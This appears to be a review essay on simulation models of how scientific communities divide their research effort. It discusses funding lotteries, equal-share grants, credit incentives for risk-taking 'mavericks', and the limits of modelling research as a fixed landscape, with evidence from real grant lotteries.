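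Avin chose this range using an experiment on grant review by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016). A librarian assigned standard key terms to each proposal, and the team measured novelty as the share of those terms that were new to the existing literature. Proposals scored best when about half their terms were new, and scores fell steeply when more than 70% were new.

Avin reasons that scientists who know this will propose projects with 30% to 50% new terms, so one step on the map keeps 50% to 70% of a project's content. Two steps keep 25% to 49%, and three keep 12.5% to 34%. For three steps, Avin instead gives 6% to 25%, which is roughly the range for four, and concludes that reviewers would almost never fund a project that far away. With the correct figures, some projects three steps away would have just under 70% new terms, and reviewers might still support them. A range of three patches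 is therefore more plausible than Avin suggests.

In the experiment, as Avin acknowledges, reviewers gave unfamiliar work lower scores, but their scores for it were not much more erratic. If reviewers penalise novelty consistently, a funder might be able to correct for it by instructing them differently, without drawing lots. New instructions would not help in the model, because reviewers there have no information about distant projects.

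### Lotteries against peer review

On maps of 100 by 100 patches or larger, the lottery did much better than peer review over 50 simulated years. On small maps, the choice of funding rule mattered less. *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour* describes an earlier version of the model, in which the lottery did slightly worse than peer review on a map of 50 by 50 patches, because it ignored useful information about past successes, but far better on a map of 500 by 500.

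Avin explains the effect of map size by arguing that explorers matter more when each scientist has more ground to cover. This fits the earlier version, where the larger map had fewer scientists per patch. But size still mattered in the later simulations, where every map had the same number of scientists per patch, so the explanation is incomplete.

Triage uses information about familiar areas of research that a lottery ignores, and it also beat peer review. Its advantage over a plain lottery is less certain. Sakamoto's summary of the results ranks triage above every rule except the ideal choice. But Avin found that triage, the lottery and the ideal choice did about equally well on large maps with all three kinds of change in significance, given the variation between runs.

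Crowding is a likely reason why a funder with perfect knowledge did no better than one drawing lots. If the funder sends many scientists to the best hill, the first major discovery there lowers the value of the other scientists' projects before their grants end. The earlier paper suggests the same explanation for why peer review did worse than renewing every grant.

The lottery's advantage over peer review shrinks as reviewers see further. On a map of 150 by 150 patches, the lottery beat peer review when reviewers could see two or three patches from past projects. Triage still beat peer review when they could see four or five, so the case for triage depends less on how far reviewers can see than the case for a pure lottery does.

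A funder might still worry that a lottery would produce more worthless projects. If significance changed only when projects were completed, peer review did more reliably ensure that each grant met a minimum quality. With all three kinds of change, this advantage was small.

Avin ran each rule only five times per setting, with a new random landscape each time. With so few runs, one rule can easily average higher just because it got better landscapes. The large gap between the lottery and peer review is unlikely to be due to chance, but small differences, such as any between triage and the lottery, are unreliable.

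### Equal shares instead of a lottery

Sakamoto argues that Avin's model favours lotteries by making newcomers unrealistically frequent and original. Under the lottery, a scientist whose grant ends has a one-in-five chance of getting another and otherwise leaves the model. Most grants therefore go to newcomers, who work at random points on the map. In reality, many new researchers come from existing laboratories and continue similar work. Avin also leaves out baseline funding, a small, steady sum for every researcher, which many countries provide through block grants to institutions.

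Sakamoto's model has 20 scientists on a map of the usual size. In each round, the funder divides 50 units of money. To represent peer review, part goes to the five scientists who discovered the most significance in the previous round. The rest goes either to everyone equally or to five lottery winners. Each unit pays for one visit to a patch on average, and scientists who do no research for two rounds in a row leave the field.

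With probability *q*, a replacement comes from another field and starts at a random point. Otherwise, it comes from one of the field's own laboratories and starts on the same patch as an existing scientist. Avin's model resembles the case of *q* = 1. Sakamoto ran each setting 1,000 times and mostly compared the share of significance that scientists had discovered after 50 rounds.

The results depended on how open the field was:

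- When *q* was below 0.2, equal shares clearly beat the lottery.
- When *q* was above 0.2, the lottery was slightly better, but the two methods performed similarly.

In a completely closed field (*q* = 0), spending any money on the lottery gave worse results than awarding it all by competition. Equal shares still helped, and after many rounds the best results came from awarding only 20% to 40% of the money by competition and dividing the rest equally. In a completely open field, the best share for competition was 60% to 80%, and how the funder distributed the rest made little difference. These results support Avin's broader conclusion that some money should bypass competition, and they come from many more runs than Avin's.

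The reason for the difference is turnover. Suppose a scientist is working in a valley between two hills and has no chance of winning the competition. If 40% of the money goes to competition, 30 units remain. With equal shares, the scientist gets 1.5 units every round. With a lottery, they have a one-in-four chance of getting 6 units and otherwise get nothing. The average grant is the same, but the chance of doing no research in a given round is very different. If *n* scientists share the 30 units, that chance is:

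*a* = (1 − *n*/20) + (*n*/20) × exp(−30/*n*)

Sakamoto's formula for the expected number of rounds before a scientist leaves then simplifies to:

expected rounds = (1 + *a*) ÷ *a*²

| | Equal shares (*n* = 20) | Lottery (*n* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing no research in a round | 22% | 75% |
| Expected rounds before leaving | about 25 | about 3 |

With equal shares, the scientist usually has time to cross the valley and find the next hill, but under the lottery they are likely to leave before reaching it. In a closed field, their replacement joins somebody else's patch, so the community loses one line of work and duplicates another. After enough replacements, everybody is working in the same area, which may not be a good one. In an open field, turnover does little harm because replacements bring new approaches.

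A funder rarely knows how open a field is in this sense. Sakamoto therefore recommends equal shares, because they do only slightly worse than a lottery when they are the wrong choice, while a lottery can do much worse than equal shares. The advantage held with different numbers of hills, but shrank when the hills were wider and the valleys between them smaller.

The recommendation depends on small grants being useful. In the model, 1.5 units of funding produce a quarter as much research as 6 units. If a project needed at least two units to get started, equal shares of 1.5 would produce nothing. Sakamoto acknowledges this problem but points to evidence that research performance is highest with medium-sized grants and that current systems concentrate money on too few people. Equal shares are probably more practical in some fields than others, since a theorist can do more with a small grant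 than someone who needs a laboratory.

### How real lotteries have gone

New Zealand's Health Research Council began awarding its Explorer Grants partly by lottery in 2013. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and a second New Zealand scheme followed in 2017 (*Mavericks and Lotteries*, 2018). All three aim to encourage novel ideas.

New Zealand's lottery for Explorer Grants seems to have saved applicants little work, although funders often hope that lotteries will reduce it. Applicants still have to write a proposal good enough to enter the draw. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of surveyed applicants said the lottery had not changed their approach to the application, and 75% said it had not changed the time they spent on it. This matters because applicants bear most of the cost of grant review, about 85% in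 the Australian case.

The German Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education held its lottery before peer review. Applicants first submitted an outline of up to 1,500 characters. The funder then drew 500 applicants at random to write full proposals for peer review, so the others never had to write one. After the change, the number of women applying rose by 10% and the number of funded projects led by women rose by 23%, according to Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process 'improves women's success rates'*.

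The British Academy introduced a partial lottery for its Small Research Grants in 2022, hoping to reduce the burden on assessors and to treat under-represented groups more fairly. *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports, citing the Academy's chief executive, that many more scholars from ethnic minorities have since applied and won grants. In 2024 the Academy extended the trial to a second scheme.

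The British and German results compare applicants before and after a change, so other events may have contributed to the differences. The figures also cover who receives the money but not which approaches they take, and in a landscape model a wider range of people helps only if they bring a wider range of approaches.

Researchers seem willing to tolerate lotteries for small, risky grants. In Austria's 1000 Ideas programme, 81% of surveyed winners and 57% of unsuccessful applicants found the lottery acceptable, though about half of each group thought it raised the risk of funding poor projects. An evaluation of the Volkswagen Foundation's scheme found a similar mix of approval and concern.

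### Did the lotteries fund more original research?

The most detailed evidence comes from the Austrian programme, which offers up to about €175,000 for two years of unusually risky research. Applications are anonymous. Members of the funder's board score them, and an international jury then recommends some for immediate funding and judges others worthy of it. The board fills the remaining places by drawing sealed letters from the second group. Between 2020 and 2025, 107 of 1,135 applications won funding.

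Vingre and colleagues compared the winners' publications before and after the award with those of unsuccessful applicants. One of three measures of originality rose, as winners increasingly combined fields in unusual ways. The other two measures and average citations showed no clear change. But this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the lottery, because it tests the whole programme, including its anonymous applications and explicit tolerance of failure.

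Vingre and colleagues also looked at whether results varied more, as one would expect from risky research. After allowing for average trends, the standard deviation of citation impact was 3.01 for 1000 Ideas winners and 2.45 for winners of the funder's ordinary grants. They attribute this gap to the programme because the gap among unsuccessful applicants was not statistically significant. But that gap was about four-fifths as large (2.97 against 2.52), so much of the extra variation may come from the kind of researcher who applies.

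Another analysis looked only at applicants who entered the draw. Their chance of winning rose by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in how unusually their earlier papers had combined fields. Applicants with more citations were less likely to win. In *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre presents this as evidence that the lottery changes what gets funded.

A fair draw cannot produce such an effect, because it gives all its entrants the same chance. The pattern probably comes from random variation in a small pool, or from the way the analysis combines draws from different years. A lottery stops reviewers from favouring highly cited applicants within the pool, but it doesn't favour original ones. To find out whether a lottery leads to more original research, evaluators would have to compare the winners with the applicants reviewers would have chosen from the same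 pool.

A survey in the same evaluation suggests that reviewers can choose risky work when a funder asks for it:

| Outcome | Strongly agreed that their project was risky |
|---|---|
| Funded outright by the jury's choice | 57% |
| Entered the lottery | 46% |
| Rejected earlier | 40% |

Only 30 people in the first group and 39 in the second answered, and they already knew their results. Still, if reviewers here were as risk-averse as advocates of lotteries fear, we would expect the opposite order.

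Lotteries can also help funders learn whether their grants work, because winners and losers differ only by chance. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, by Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, used the New Zealand draw this way, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Such a trial measures how winning affects researchers, but it does not test whether reviewers would have picked better projects.

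None of this tests triage directly. In New Zealand and Austria, reviewers first select the proposals they consider good enough, and the lottery then chooses among them. Avin's triage instead draws from projects that reviewers cannot assess. A real funder would probably never skip the screening, since some of those projects would be nonsense, but screening also lets reviewers reject the unfamiliar ideas that triage is meant to protect. Evidence on other designs may exist but not be public. RoRI's *The experimental research funders handbook*, written for a consortium of funders and universities, notes that many organisations have not widely shared the details and effects of their trials.

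### How much weight should funders give the models?

Avin warns against basing policy directly on a single idealised model. In the 2018 paper, Avin presents the models mainly as a way to clarify the trade-off between exploring and relying on past experience, and adds considerations they omit, such as cost and fairness.

In *Should we fund research randomly?* (2019), the philosopher Baptiste Bedessem argues that supporters of lotteries overestimate how often a project is so isolated that nobody can judge its value. Most projects share techniques, materials or goals with work in other fields. In 1941, for example, George Beadle and Edward Tatum investigated how genes relate to enzymes by growing a mould without certain nutrients. They chose vitamins that mattered to food companies, so their work was also useful to people with no interest in the theory of genes.

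If Bedessem is right, reviewers from several fields could together see much further than two patches, and Avin's results suggest that peer review would then do as well as a lottery. Bedessem prefers to decentralise project evaluation. But one example cannot show how common such connections are, and the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues indicates that reviewers do mark down very novel proposals. Reviewers from other fields would help only if they recognised the value that specialists missed.

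Modellers can also base their simulations more closely on real funding. *A mid-level approach to modeling scientific communities* (2019) adds publication data and findings from studies of peer review to a landscape model, on the grounds that purely theoretical models show only what could happen. Avin takes a small step in this direction by using the novelty data to set one number in a model whose other settings are largely invented.

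Sakamoto is more confident, arguing that the case for equal shares is general because it holds across many settings. The turnover formula doesn't depend on the shape of the landscape. But varying the settings cannot test an assumption that every version of the model shares, such as the rule that scientists without money soon leave the field. Applicants to the Austrian programme had to hold at least a half-time post that the grant did not pay for, so those who lost the draw could stay in research. The harm that lotteries do in Sakamoto's model would be much smaller for them than for researchers whose jobs depend on the next grant.

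## Why would a scientist choose to be a maverick?

A scientist who wants recognition has a reason to be a maverick if risky work suits their abilities, or if few rivals are working on the same topic. But the number of scientists with such a reason may not be the number their field needs. In a simulation, the modeller sets the number of agents of each type. Real scientists choose their own projects, so a model's best mix of mavericks and followers may be one that no community would reach or keep.

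In Thoma's model, extractors do so much better than explorers that she asks why anybody would choose to explore. She suggests that social and financial rewards could make exploring attractive enough for some scientists. In Weisberg and Muldoon's 2009 model, by contrast, it is hard to explain why anybody would choose to be a follower, unless being a maverick costs more, as they assume.

### Can credit produce the right mix?

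The philosopher Remco Heesen (2019), in *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, doubts that rewards can do this reliably. The main reward in science is credit, meaning recognition from other scientists through publications, citations, prizes and jobs. Heesen leaves out landscapes and defines a maverick as an "impact-seeker", who takes on high-risk, high-reward projects, as opposed to a "safety-seeker". Unlike Weisberg and Muldoon's mavericks, an impact-seeker may work on an already crowded topic.

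In this model, a scientist choosing a project considers three things:

- *p*, the chance that the project produces a publishable result
- *c*, the impact of that result, which Heesen assumes is equal to the credit for it
- *λ*, the speed of the work, or how many such projects the scientist could finish per unit of time

A scientist can't have all three. Speed falls as *p* or *c* rises, each further increase costs at least as much speed as the last, and certain success would take forever. The scientist's expected credit per unit of time is:

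expected credit = *p* × *c* × *λ*

Heesen proves that exactly one combination of *p* and *c* gives a scientist the most credit. Nobody can therefore switch between seeking impact and seeking safety without losing credit. If two scientists who want as much credit as possible make different choices, it must be because they face different trade-offs. Heesen calls these differences predispositions, and illustrates them with two scientists:

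speed of scientist 1 = 1 − ¾*p*⁴ − ¾*c* − ¼(*p* + *c*)²

speed of scientist 2 = 1 − ¾*p* − ¾*c*⁴ − ¼(*p* + *c*)²

A moderate chance of success costs the first scientist little speed, because *p*⁴ is small unless *p* is close to 1. For the second scientist, moderate impact is cheap for the same reason. The table shows their best choices under ordinary credit, and under a scheme that rewards the square of a result's impact:

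| | Ordinary credit: chance of success | Ordinary credit: impact | Extra reward: chance of success | Extra reward: impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist 1 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Scientist 2 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

Under ordinary credit, the first scientist would earn about 14% less by copying the second scientist's choice.

The next step in the argument is that scientists' predispositions are unrelated to what their community needs. Suppose the best mix is 60% impact-seekers, but only 30% of scientists have the second kind of trade-off. Ordinary credit will not close the gap. The extra reward makes everyone take more risks, but it affects all scientists with the same trade-off equally, so it cannot turn only some of them into impact-seekers.

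On this argument, a good mix of the two types would be a coincidence, though neither type need die out. The argument also depends on predispositions staying much the same throughout a career. Heesen supports this with studies finding that scientists' productivity is constant on average and that their high-impact papers come at random points in their careers. Even so, training might shape a predisposition before it settles, and a field can change whom it recruits. *Some remark on the division of cognitive labor* also gives training and recruitment a key role, for the related reason that moving a scientist from one method to another always involves some loss.

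Some scientists may also take risks out of curiosity or a sense of duty. In *Open access publication in the spotlight*, a University of Groningen interview about his work, Thijs Ringelberg questions models in which scientists follow credit without any shared norms about right and wrong behaviour. Motives other than credit could lead some scientists to become mavericks, but there is no more reason to expect the right number from these motives than from credit.

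### Which labs leave successors?

The mix of strategies can change even if no scientist ever changes strategy, because some labs train more of the next generation than others. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, simulates this process with 100 labs, each of which is equally likely to start out cautious or risk-taking. Every round has three steps:

1. Each lab attempts a project. Cautious labs succeed 80% of the time and earn one unit of credit per success. Risk-taking labs succeed less often but earn between 2 and 20 units, depending on the simulation.
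2. The oldest lab in a random sample closes.
3. The lab with the most accumulated credit in another random sample produces a new lab, which a former student runs in the same style.

Risk-taking labs differ in their chance of success. In one typical setting, about a third never succeed, the average chance is 5%, and the highest possible chance is 18%. If a success earns 10 units, the average risk-taking lab earns about 0.5 units per round, compared with 0.8 for a cautious lab. But the best risk-taking labs earn up to 1.8, and only the top-earning labs leave successors.

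Selection can therefore favour risk-taking even when it earns labs less on average. With a reward of 10 units, risk-taking and cautious labs took over equally often. With a reward of nearly 16, at which both types earn the same on average, risk-taking labs took over in every run. Tougher competition also helped risk-taking labs, because it left room only for the very top labs. The philosopher Kyle Stanford had suggested that competition makes science more cautious. Competition could do both, discouraging individuals from taking risks while rewarding the few risk-takers who succeed.

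A different advantage of cautious work is that students can usually repeat it. An economist who models household bargaining can train students to build more such models, but a student of Einstein's probably can't match his discoveries. To represent this, O'Connor varies the probability that a new risk-taking lab inherits its parent's chance of success rather than drawing one at random.

With a reward of 7 units, cautious labs usually took over when students rarely inherited their lab's chance of success, and risk-taking became more common as inheritance became more reliable. The best risk-taking lab in this setting earns about 1.3 units per round. Its students earn the same if they inherit its chance of success. Otherwise they average less than 0.4 units, about half what a cautious lab earns, and the line soon ends.

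Larger rewards, success that students can inherit, better odds for risky projects, or tougher competition can reverse the spread of cautious work. Large enough rewards can do so on their own, as they did in the runs with rewards of 10 and 16, which had no inheritance. Inheritance also makes risk-taking less risky over time, because the labs that spread are those with high chances of success. These labs are then continuing a proven line of work, so they look less like mavericks.

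None of these conditions maintains a mix of risk-taking and cautious labs. A lab's earnings don't depend on how many other labs take risks, so being rare brings no advantage, and one type eventually dies out. The model also makes this outcome inevitable because students never switch styles. O'Connor acknowledges that it leaves out one pressure towards caution, which is that young researchers often have to publish quickly to get a job.

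### Why scientists might reject larger prizes for risk

Larger rewards for major discoveries encourage scientists to take risks in both models, but scientists may not want such rewards. In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (2024), Gross and Bergstrom start from the fact that the scientific community sees a scientist's results but not their effort or the risk they took. A project may fail because it was ambitious or because the scientist was lazy. If the community rewards publications to encourage hard work, it also punishes scientists whose ambitious projects fail.

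In the model's main example, a project with risk *r* fails with probability *r* if the scientist works as hard as possible. If it succeeds, its average value is also *r*. The expected value is therefore *r*(1 − *r*), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *r* = 0.5 and half of all projects fail. The reward scheme that scientists like best produces an expected value of only about 0.20, because it leads them to take fewer risks and work less hard.

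A planner who cared mainly about discoveries could reach 0.25 by rewarding major ones much more. But scientists would be worse off, since each would be more likely to have little to show for their work. Because scientists largely decide among themselves what earns prestige, they settle for safer research.

Gross and Bergstrom assume that all scientists are alike and that each carries out only one study. Their model can explain why a whole community takes too few risks, but not which mix of strategies its members adopt. A scientist running several projects at once could balance a risky one with safer ones, which would reduce the shortage of risk-taking.

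### Can anyone bring about the right amount of diversity?

Diversity benefits a scientific community only up to a point. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, want scientists to test a range of theories for long enough to find the best one and then move on. In their example of stopping too early, an influential but flawed 1954 study convinced stomach ulcer researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and the bacterial explanation did not recover until the 1980s. But testing weak theories for too long wastes money and, in medicine, can harm patients.

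Mathematicians have worked out how much exploring is best for one person choosing repeatedly among a few known options. A simple rule that comes close is to usually choose the option that looks best and occasionally try another. A community could copy this rule by having a few labs always test the less promising theories and report what they find.

Wu and O'Connor see several obstacles to doing this in practice. Scientists choose their own topics, and changing topic may require new equipment or years of retraining. Results often fail to reach the people who need them. Experts also disagree about which theories are promising, so even a funder with full control might not know how to divide the work. No one can be sure how hard a new problem is, either. A drug that loses to its rival in every trial might still work extremely well in combination with another therapy, and researchers who had dropped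 it would never find out.

A field can therefore only approximate the right amount of diversity. Wu and O'Connor think funders are best placed to try, by giving most of their money to promising theories and smaller amounts to others. Where changing topic is expensive, they suggest long-term grants to protect labs that pursue unpopular ideas. They reject some measures that help in simulations, such as limiting communication between scientists, because slower learning and lasting disagreement would probably outweigh the benefits. Their plan has limited reach, since businesses pay for 72% of research and development in the United States and may have different aims from public funders.

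Scientists who test unpromising theories are less likely to discover anything and earn credit for it, while everyone else can read their results without taking the risk. According to Wu and O'Connor, *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (Kummerfeld and Zollman, 2016) finds that scientists left to themselves explore too little as a result. Wu and O'Connor suggest that funders compensate risk-takers, partly out of fairness and partly to attract more of them, but they do not say how much compensation would be enough.

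### Do crowded topics push scientists elsewhere?

A more hopeful answer comes from the models of Kitcher and Strevens, in which the race to be first makes crowded projects less attractive. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, work this out for a race to solve a single problem. A scientist who joins pays a start-up cost and gives up other research until somebody wins. The expected gain is:

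gain = (*h* ÷ *H*) × (*V* − *xd*) − *F*

Here *h* is the scientist's own skill and resources, and *H* is the total for everyone in the race. *V* is the prize, *d* is the difficulty of the problem, *x* is the value of the other research the scientist gives up, and *F* is the start-up cost.

In one example, Alice, Bob and Carol could each try to decode some prehistoric symbols. Their values of *h* are 10, 5 and 4. The prize *V* is 20, the difficulty *d* is 5, the value of other research *x* is 1 and the start-up cost is 4, so *V* − *xd* = 20 − 5 = 15. If Carol were alone in the race, she would expect to gain 15 − 4 = 11. If Alice and Bob are already in it, she would expect (4 ÷ 19) × 15 − 4, a loss of about 0.8, so she stays out.

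This partly answers Heesen, in whose model scientists earn the same credit per unit of time however many rivals they have. The same would be true in this race if joining were free, because rivals would shorten the race without changing what a scientist gains per unit of time. But when joining is expensive, a scientist needs a good chance of winning to recover the cost. New equipment and training are often expensive, so many scientists have a reason, missing from Heesen's model, to avoid crowded topics.

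Avoiding crowded topics does not ensure that the right number of people work on each one. When Alice and Bob both join the race, their expected gains are 6 and 1, a total of 7, whereas Alice alone would gain 11. Bob's entry cuts the expected time to a solution by a third. That may or may not be worth the loss of 4, but Bob does not consider the value of speed to society when he decides. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that self-interest can spread scientists out efficiently but may not. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens examined how too many scientists could still crowd into one line of research.

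In *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, Kleinberg and Oren show that a community can become more productive when some questions earn more credit than they deserve. Bergstrom and colleagues report that Kleinberg and Oren also found cases in which the credit system was too inflexible to produce an efficient outcome.

Rewards that spread scientists well across topics may not produce a good mix of impact-seekers and safety-seekers. Strevens argued that credit should be proportional to impact so that scientists spread out among separate problems. An extra reward for high-impact work would break that rule, so using one to improve the mix could worsen the spread across topics.

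This conflict is more serious if science needs different kinds of scientists than if it only needs scientists working on different things. The landscape models support spreading scientists out much more strongly than they support mixing strategies. If spreading out is enough, credit for being first resolves much of the conflict, at least where scientists can see which topics are crowded and roughly how promising the others are. It guides them less when nobody has tried an approach, because they cannot easily estimate its chance of success or the reward.

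## Can research be represented as a fixed landscape?

A fixed landscape can represent research on a narrow topic over a short period if findings are reliable and no discovery changes the value of other work. Few topics meet these conditions for long. Weisberg and Muldoon acknowledge that in their model, research costs nothing, every approach takes equally long to investigate, significance never changes, and scientists never make mistakes. Treating research as a map also means assuming that everyone sees the same heights, that every possible approach is on the map from the start, and that distance shows how similar two approaches are.

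### Significance that never changes

In Weisberg and Muldoon's 2009 landscape, a discovery does not change the value of any approach, including the one that produced it. They acknowledge that real scientists gain little from repeating well-explored approaches, but they leave this out of the model and do not, for example, limit the number of papers that one approach can yield.

A fixed landscape fits poorly with the modelers' own example of synthetic DNA, because it cannot show how each group's success made the next group's approach much more valuable.

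The time taken to find both peaks is a sensible measure only if the peaks last. Mavericks usually stop at a peak, which counts as success on a fixed landscape but would leave them working on something of little value if peaks could be exhausted. In several later models, including Avin's model of funding, approaches can run out or change in value, so a community also needs somebody to find the next good area.

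### Significance on which everyone agrees

Weisberg and Muldoon assume that scientists agree on how significant each approach is, both to keep the model simple and to match Kitcher's and Strevens's models. They suggest that later models could give each approach several values, such as scientific, technological and monetary significance, which each scientist would combine in their own way.

Suppose, as an invented example, that two HIV trials differ in how much they reveal about the virus and in how useful they are to clinics:

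| | Understanding | Usefulness | Overall, with equal weights | Overall, with 80% weight on understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Trial B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

A scientist who weights the two values equally prefers trial B, while one who cares mostly about understanding prefers trial A.

Followers depend on agreement about which patches are valuable, because they treat a colleague's good result as good for them too. Without that agreement, following a colleague could lead to a patch that is worse by the follower's own standards. Disagreement might also help, since hill climbers with different values would climb different hills and spread out without any mavericks. But it would be unclear how to score such a community, because its members would value patches differently.

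### Research that costs nothing

In the 2009 model, a visit to a patch could mean reading the literature, running an experiment or talking to a colleague. The model treats these alike because it doesn't include research costs.

Mavericks try the most new approaches, so they do best in models where investigating a new approach takes no extra time. When Pöyhönen made new approaches slow to investigate, an even mix of mavericks and followers did better than mavericks alone.

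Learning from colleagues also takes no time in the 2009 model. *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) makes both research and learning take time. Scientists need 30 simulated days to investigate a hypothesis fully, and they do no research of their own on a day when they take in others' results. Even so, groups that shared nothing with other groups were the slowest and the least likely to favour the best theory. Learning from others can therefore be worth the lost research time, at least when scientists exchange results only every five days, as they did here.

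### Findings that are never wrong

Mavericks avoid explored patches, so they would be slow to correct misleading results if visits could produce them. Alexander and colleagues warn that mavericks could miss a wrongly reported peak for a very long time if mistakes were common enough. They did not simulate this, but a simple calculation shows how much repeat visits could help.

Suppose a landscape has two peaks, and each visit to a peak has a 10% chance of making it look worthless. If nobody goes back after the first visit, the chance that the community recognises both peaks is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If three scientists visit each peak independently, and one good result is enough to revive interest, the chance rises to (1 − 0.1³)², or about 0.998.

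Followers would provide only some of these repeat visits. They move to an explored patch if its reported value is higher than their own patch's, so they would check apparent successes and expose false ones, but would rarely check apparent failures. Controls might check them, because they ignore colleagues' reports and could walk onto the peak by chance. Errors are therefore a possible reason, missing from the 2009 model, to have a mixed community. However, a single rule might work as well if it made everyone occasionally repeat a disappointing result.

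Borg and colleagues built a landscape on which later work can overturn earlier findings. Each theory is a tree of hypotheses, and a rival theory may contain an undiscovered objection to one of those hypotheses. A scientist who discovers an objection looks for a reply, and scientists regularly compare how many hypotheses they can defend in each theory. They may accept a hypothesis that later fails, or give up one that further work would have rescued. When each group worked on a single theory and hid objections to it from other groups, the community was less likely to favour the best theory.

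### A complete map with meaningful distances

All 10,201 approaches are on the 2009 map from the beginning. Scientists can discover what an approach is worth, but they can't invent a new one. Epistemic progress is the share of all valuable approaches that scientists have explored, so it requires a fixed total. A new instrument or theory would add approaches and might connect distant old ones. In Avin's model, major discoveries create new hills, but only among approaches already on the map. In Borg and colleagues' model, scientists can reach some hypotheses only through others, but the program lays out every tree before the search starts. If new approaches kept appearing, a community would never finish exploring, and the case for keeping some mavericks would not weaken as scientists explored more of the map.

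The map also needs a way to decide which approaches are close together. Alexander and colleagues give the example of two stretches of DNA that differ only in that one has adenine where the other has thymine. It is unclear whether they would be closer if the differing base were guanine instead. Approaches to treating HIV raise the same problem. A weekly treatment cycle is closer to a fortnightly one than to a monthly one, but there is no obvious way to say that one drug is twice as far from a second drug as from a third.

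Controls, followers and mavericks need to know only which patches are neighbours. Thoma's explorers and the members of the swarm need actual distances, because their rules depend on how far away other people's work is. Alexander and colleagues admit that such distances may be meaningless. If they are, it is unclear how a result about how far apart scientists should stay applies to real research.

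Scientists may differ on which solutions are neighbours. In a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page that Alexander and colleagues discuss, each problem solver describes the possible solutions in their own way. A small change under one description could be a large one under another, so one scientist might see an easy improvement where another sees none.

*An Agent-based Model of Citation Behavior* (2025) starts from a network of papers linked by citations instead of a grid, because its authors expect ideas to have richer connections than a flat map allows. The data come from research on exosomes, tiny packages that cells release. A network needs no measure of distance across the whole field. However, citations are an imperfect sign of similarity, since scientists also cite papers out of habit or because the authors are famous.

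### Two dimensions or many

Weisberg and Muldoon note that landscapes more complex than their own often have more local peaks. Yet extra dimensions also provide more directions in which to look for higher ground. A simple calculation shows how both can be true. On a grid with *d* dimensions, each patch has 3^*d* − 1 neighbours. If the heights of neighbouring patches were unrelated, the chance that a patch was higher than all its neighbours would be 1 in 3^*d*:

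| Dimensions | Neighbours per patch | Chance that a patch is a local peak | Expected local peaks on a grid 101 patches wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 in 9 | about 1,100 |
| 3 | 26 | 1 in 27 | about 38,000 |
| 10 | 59,048 | 1 in 59,049 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ |

The landscape has more local peaks in total, but each patch is much less likely to be a peak. This does not necessarily make the search easier, because a scientist with 59,048 neighbouring approaches may need a long time to find a better one.

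The effect of adding dimensions also depends on how the beliefs interact. Adding beliefs did not help lone scientists in Alexander and colleagues' simulations on NK landscapes with random values. When the value of each belief depended on two others, scientists reached an average height of about 0.70 whether they had 8 beliefs or 96. When it depended on all the others, the average fell from 0.67 with 8 beliefs to 0.58 with 96.

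### Replicators and mavericks on noisy data

*Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (Devezer, Nardin and colleagues, 2018) replaces the landscape with a list of 14 statistical models, one of which is true. Each model predicts an outcome from up to three factors and may include interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. In each step, a scientist proposes a model and tests it against the current consensus on 100 new observations. The model that scores better becomes the consensus, but a false model sometimes wins because the data are noisy.

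The simulated community has four types of scientist:

- The theory tester changes the consensus model by a single factor.
- The boundary tester adds interactions to the consensus model.
- The maverick ignores the consensus and picks any model at random.
- The replicator repeats the previous experiment with new data.

Unlike Weisberg and Muldoon's mavericks, this maverick does not avoid ideas that others have tested, so she can propose the true model again after it has lost a test by bad luck.

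Devezer and colleagues first ran the simulation without replicators and with little noise. They compared communities in which 99% of scientists were of one type with communities split equally among the three types. The table shows how much of the time the true model was the consensus under two standard scoring methods. Both methods penalise complicated models, but the Schwarz criterion does so more heavily.

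| Community | Akaike criterion | Schwarz criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly theory testers | 47% | 67% |
| Mostly mavericks | 41% | 72% |
| Mostly boundary testers | 25% | 48% |
| Equal mix | 36% | 62% |

Boundary testers did badly because they kept proposing models that were too complicated.

Devezer and colleagues then added replicators, varied the noise, and stopped the theory testers and boundary testers from proposing anything outside their usual strategy. Communities of mavericks found the truth fastest. Communities of boundary testers took almost 1,600 steps on average to find it, yet their results were almost perfectly reproducible. They often compared two very different false models, so new data favoured the same one every time. Across all the simulations, the share of results that replicators could reproduce was almost uncorrelated with the time spent on the true model (−0.02).

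Repeating an experiment can show that a result wasn't a fluke, but it can't reveal that nobody has tested the right idea. If the true model isn't among those being compared, good statistical methods will tend to pick the closest false one, and replications will tend to confirm it.

Devezer and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that diversity protects against the worst results, which is weaker than their conclusion that it optimises discovery. The equal mix of all four types did better than the worst uniform community on every measure, and its results varied little. But it was not always the best choice. Without replicators, the equal mix held the true model for less time than communities of theory testers or mavericks did.

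The simulation probably understates the value of replicators and overstates that of mavericks. Its community keeps no record of past tests, so repeated confirmations don't add up, and a consensus model that has won a hundred tests can be overturned by losing one. Devezer and colleagues acknowledge this and say it may exaggerate the mavericks' role. The short list of models also helps mavericks, because a random pick from 14 has about a 7% chance of being the true model. If there were a million models, a random pick would almost never be the true one.

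### What an idealised model can establish

A model can show that an effect is possible. Thoma's simulations, for example, show that a mix of explorers and extractors can do better than either type alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a demonstration needs no empirical data, as long as the program works as intended. Mayo-Wilson and Kevin Zollman compare such models to thought experiments, with the advantage that a computer can follow interactions too complex to work out in one's head.

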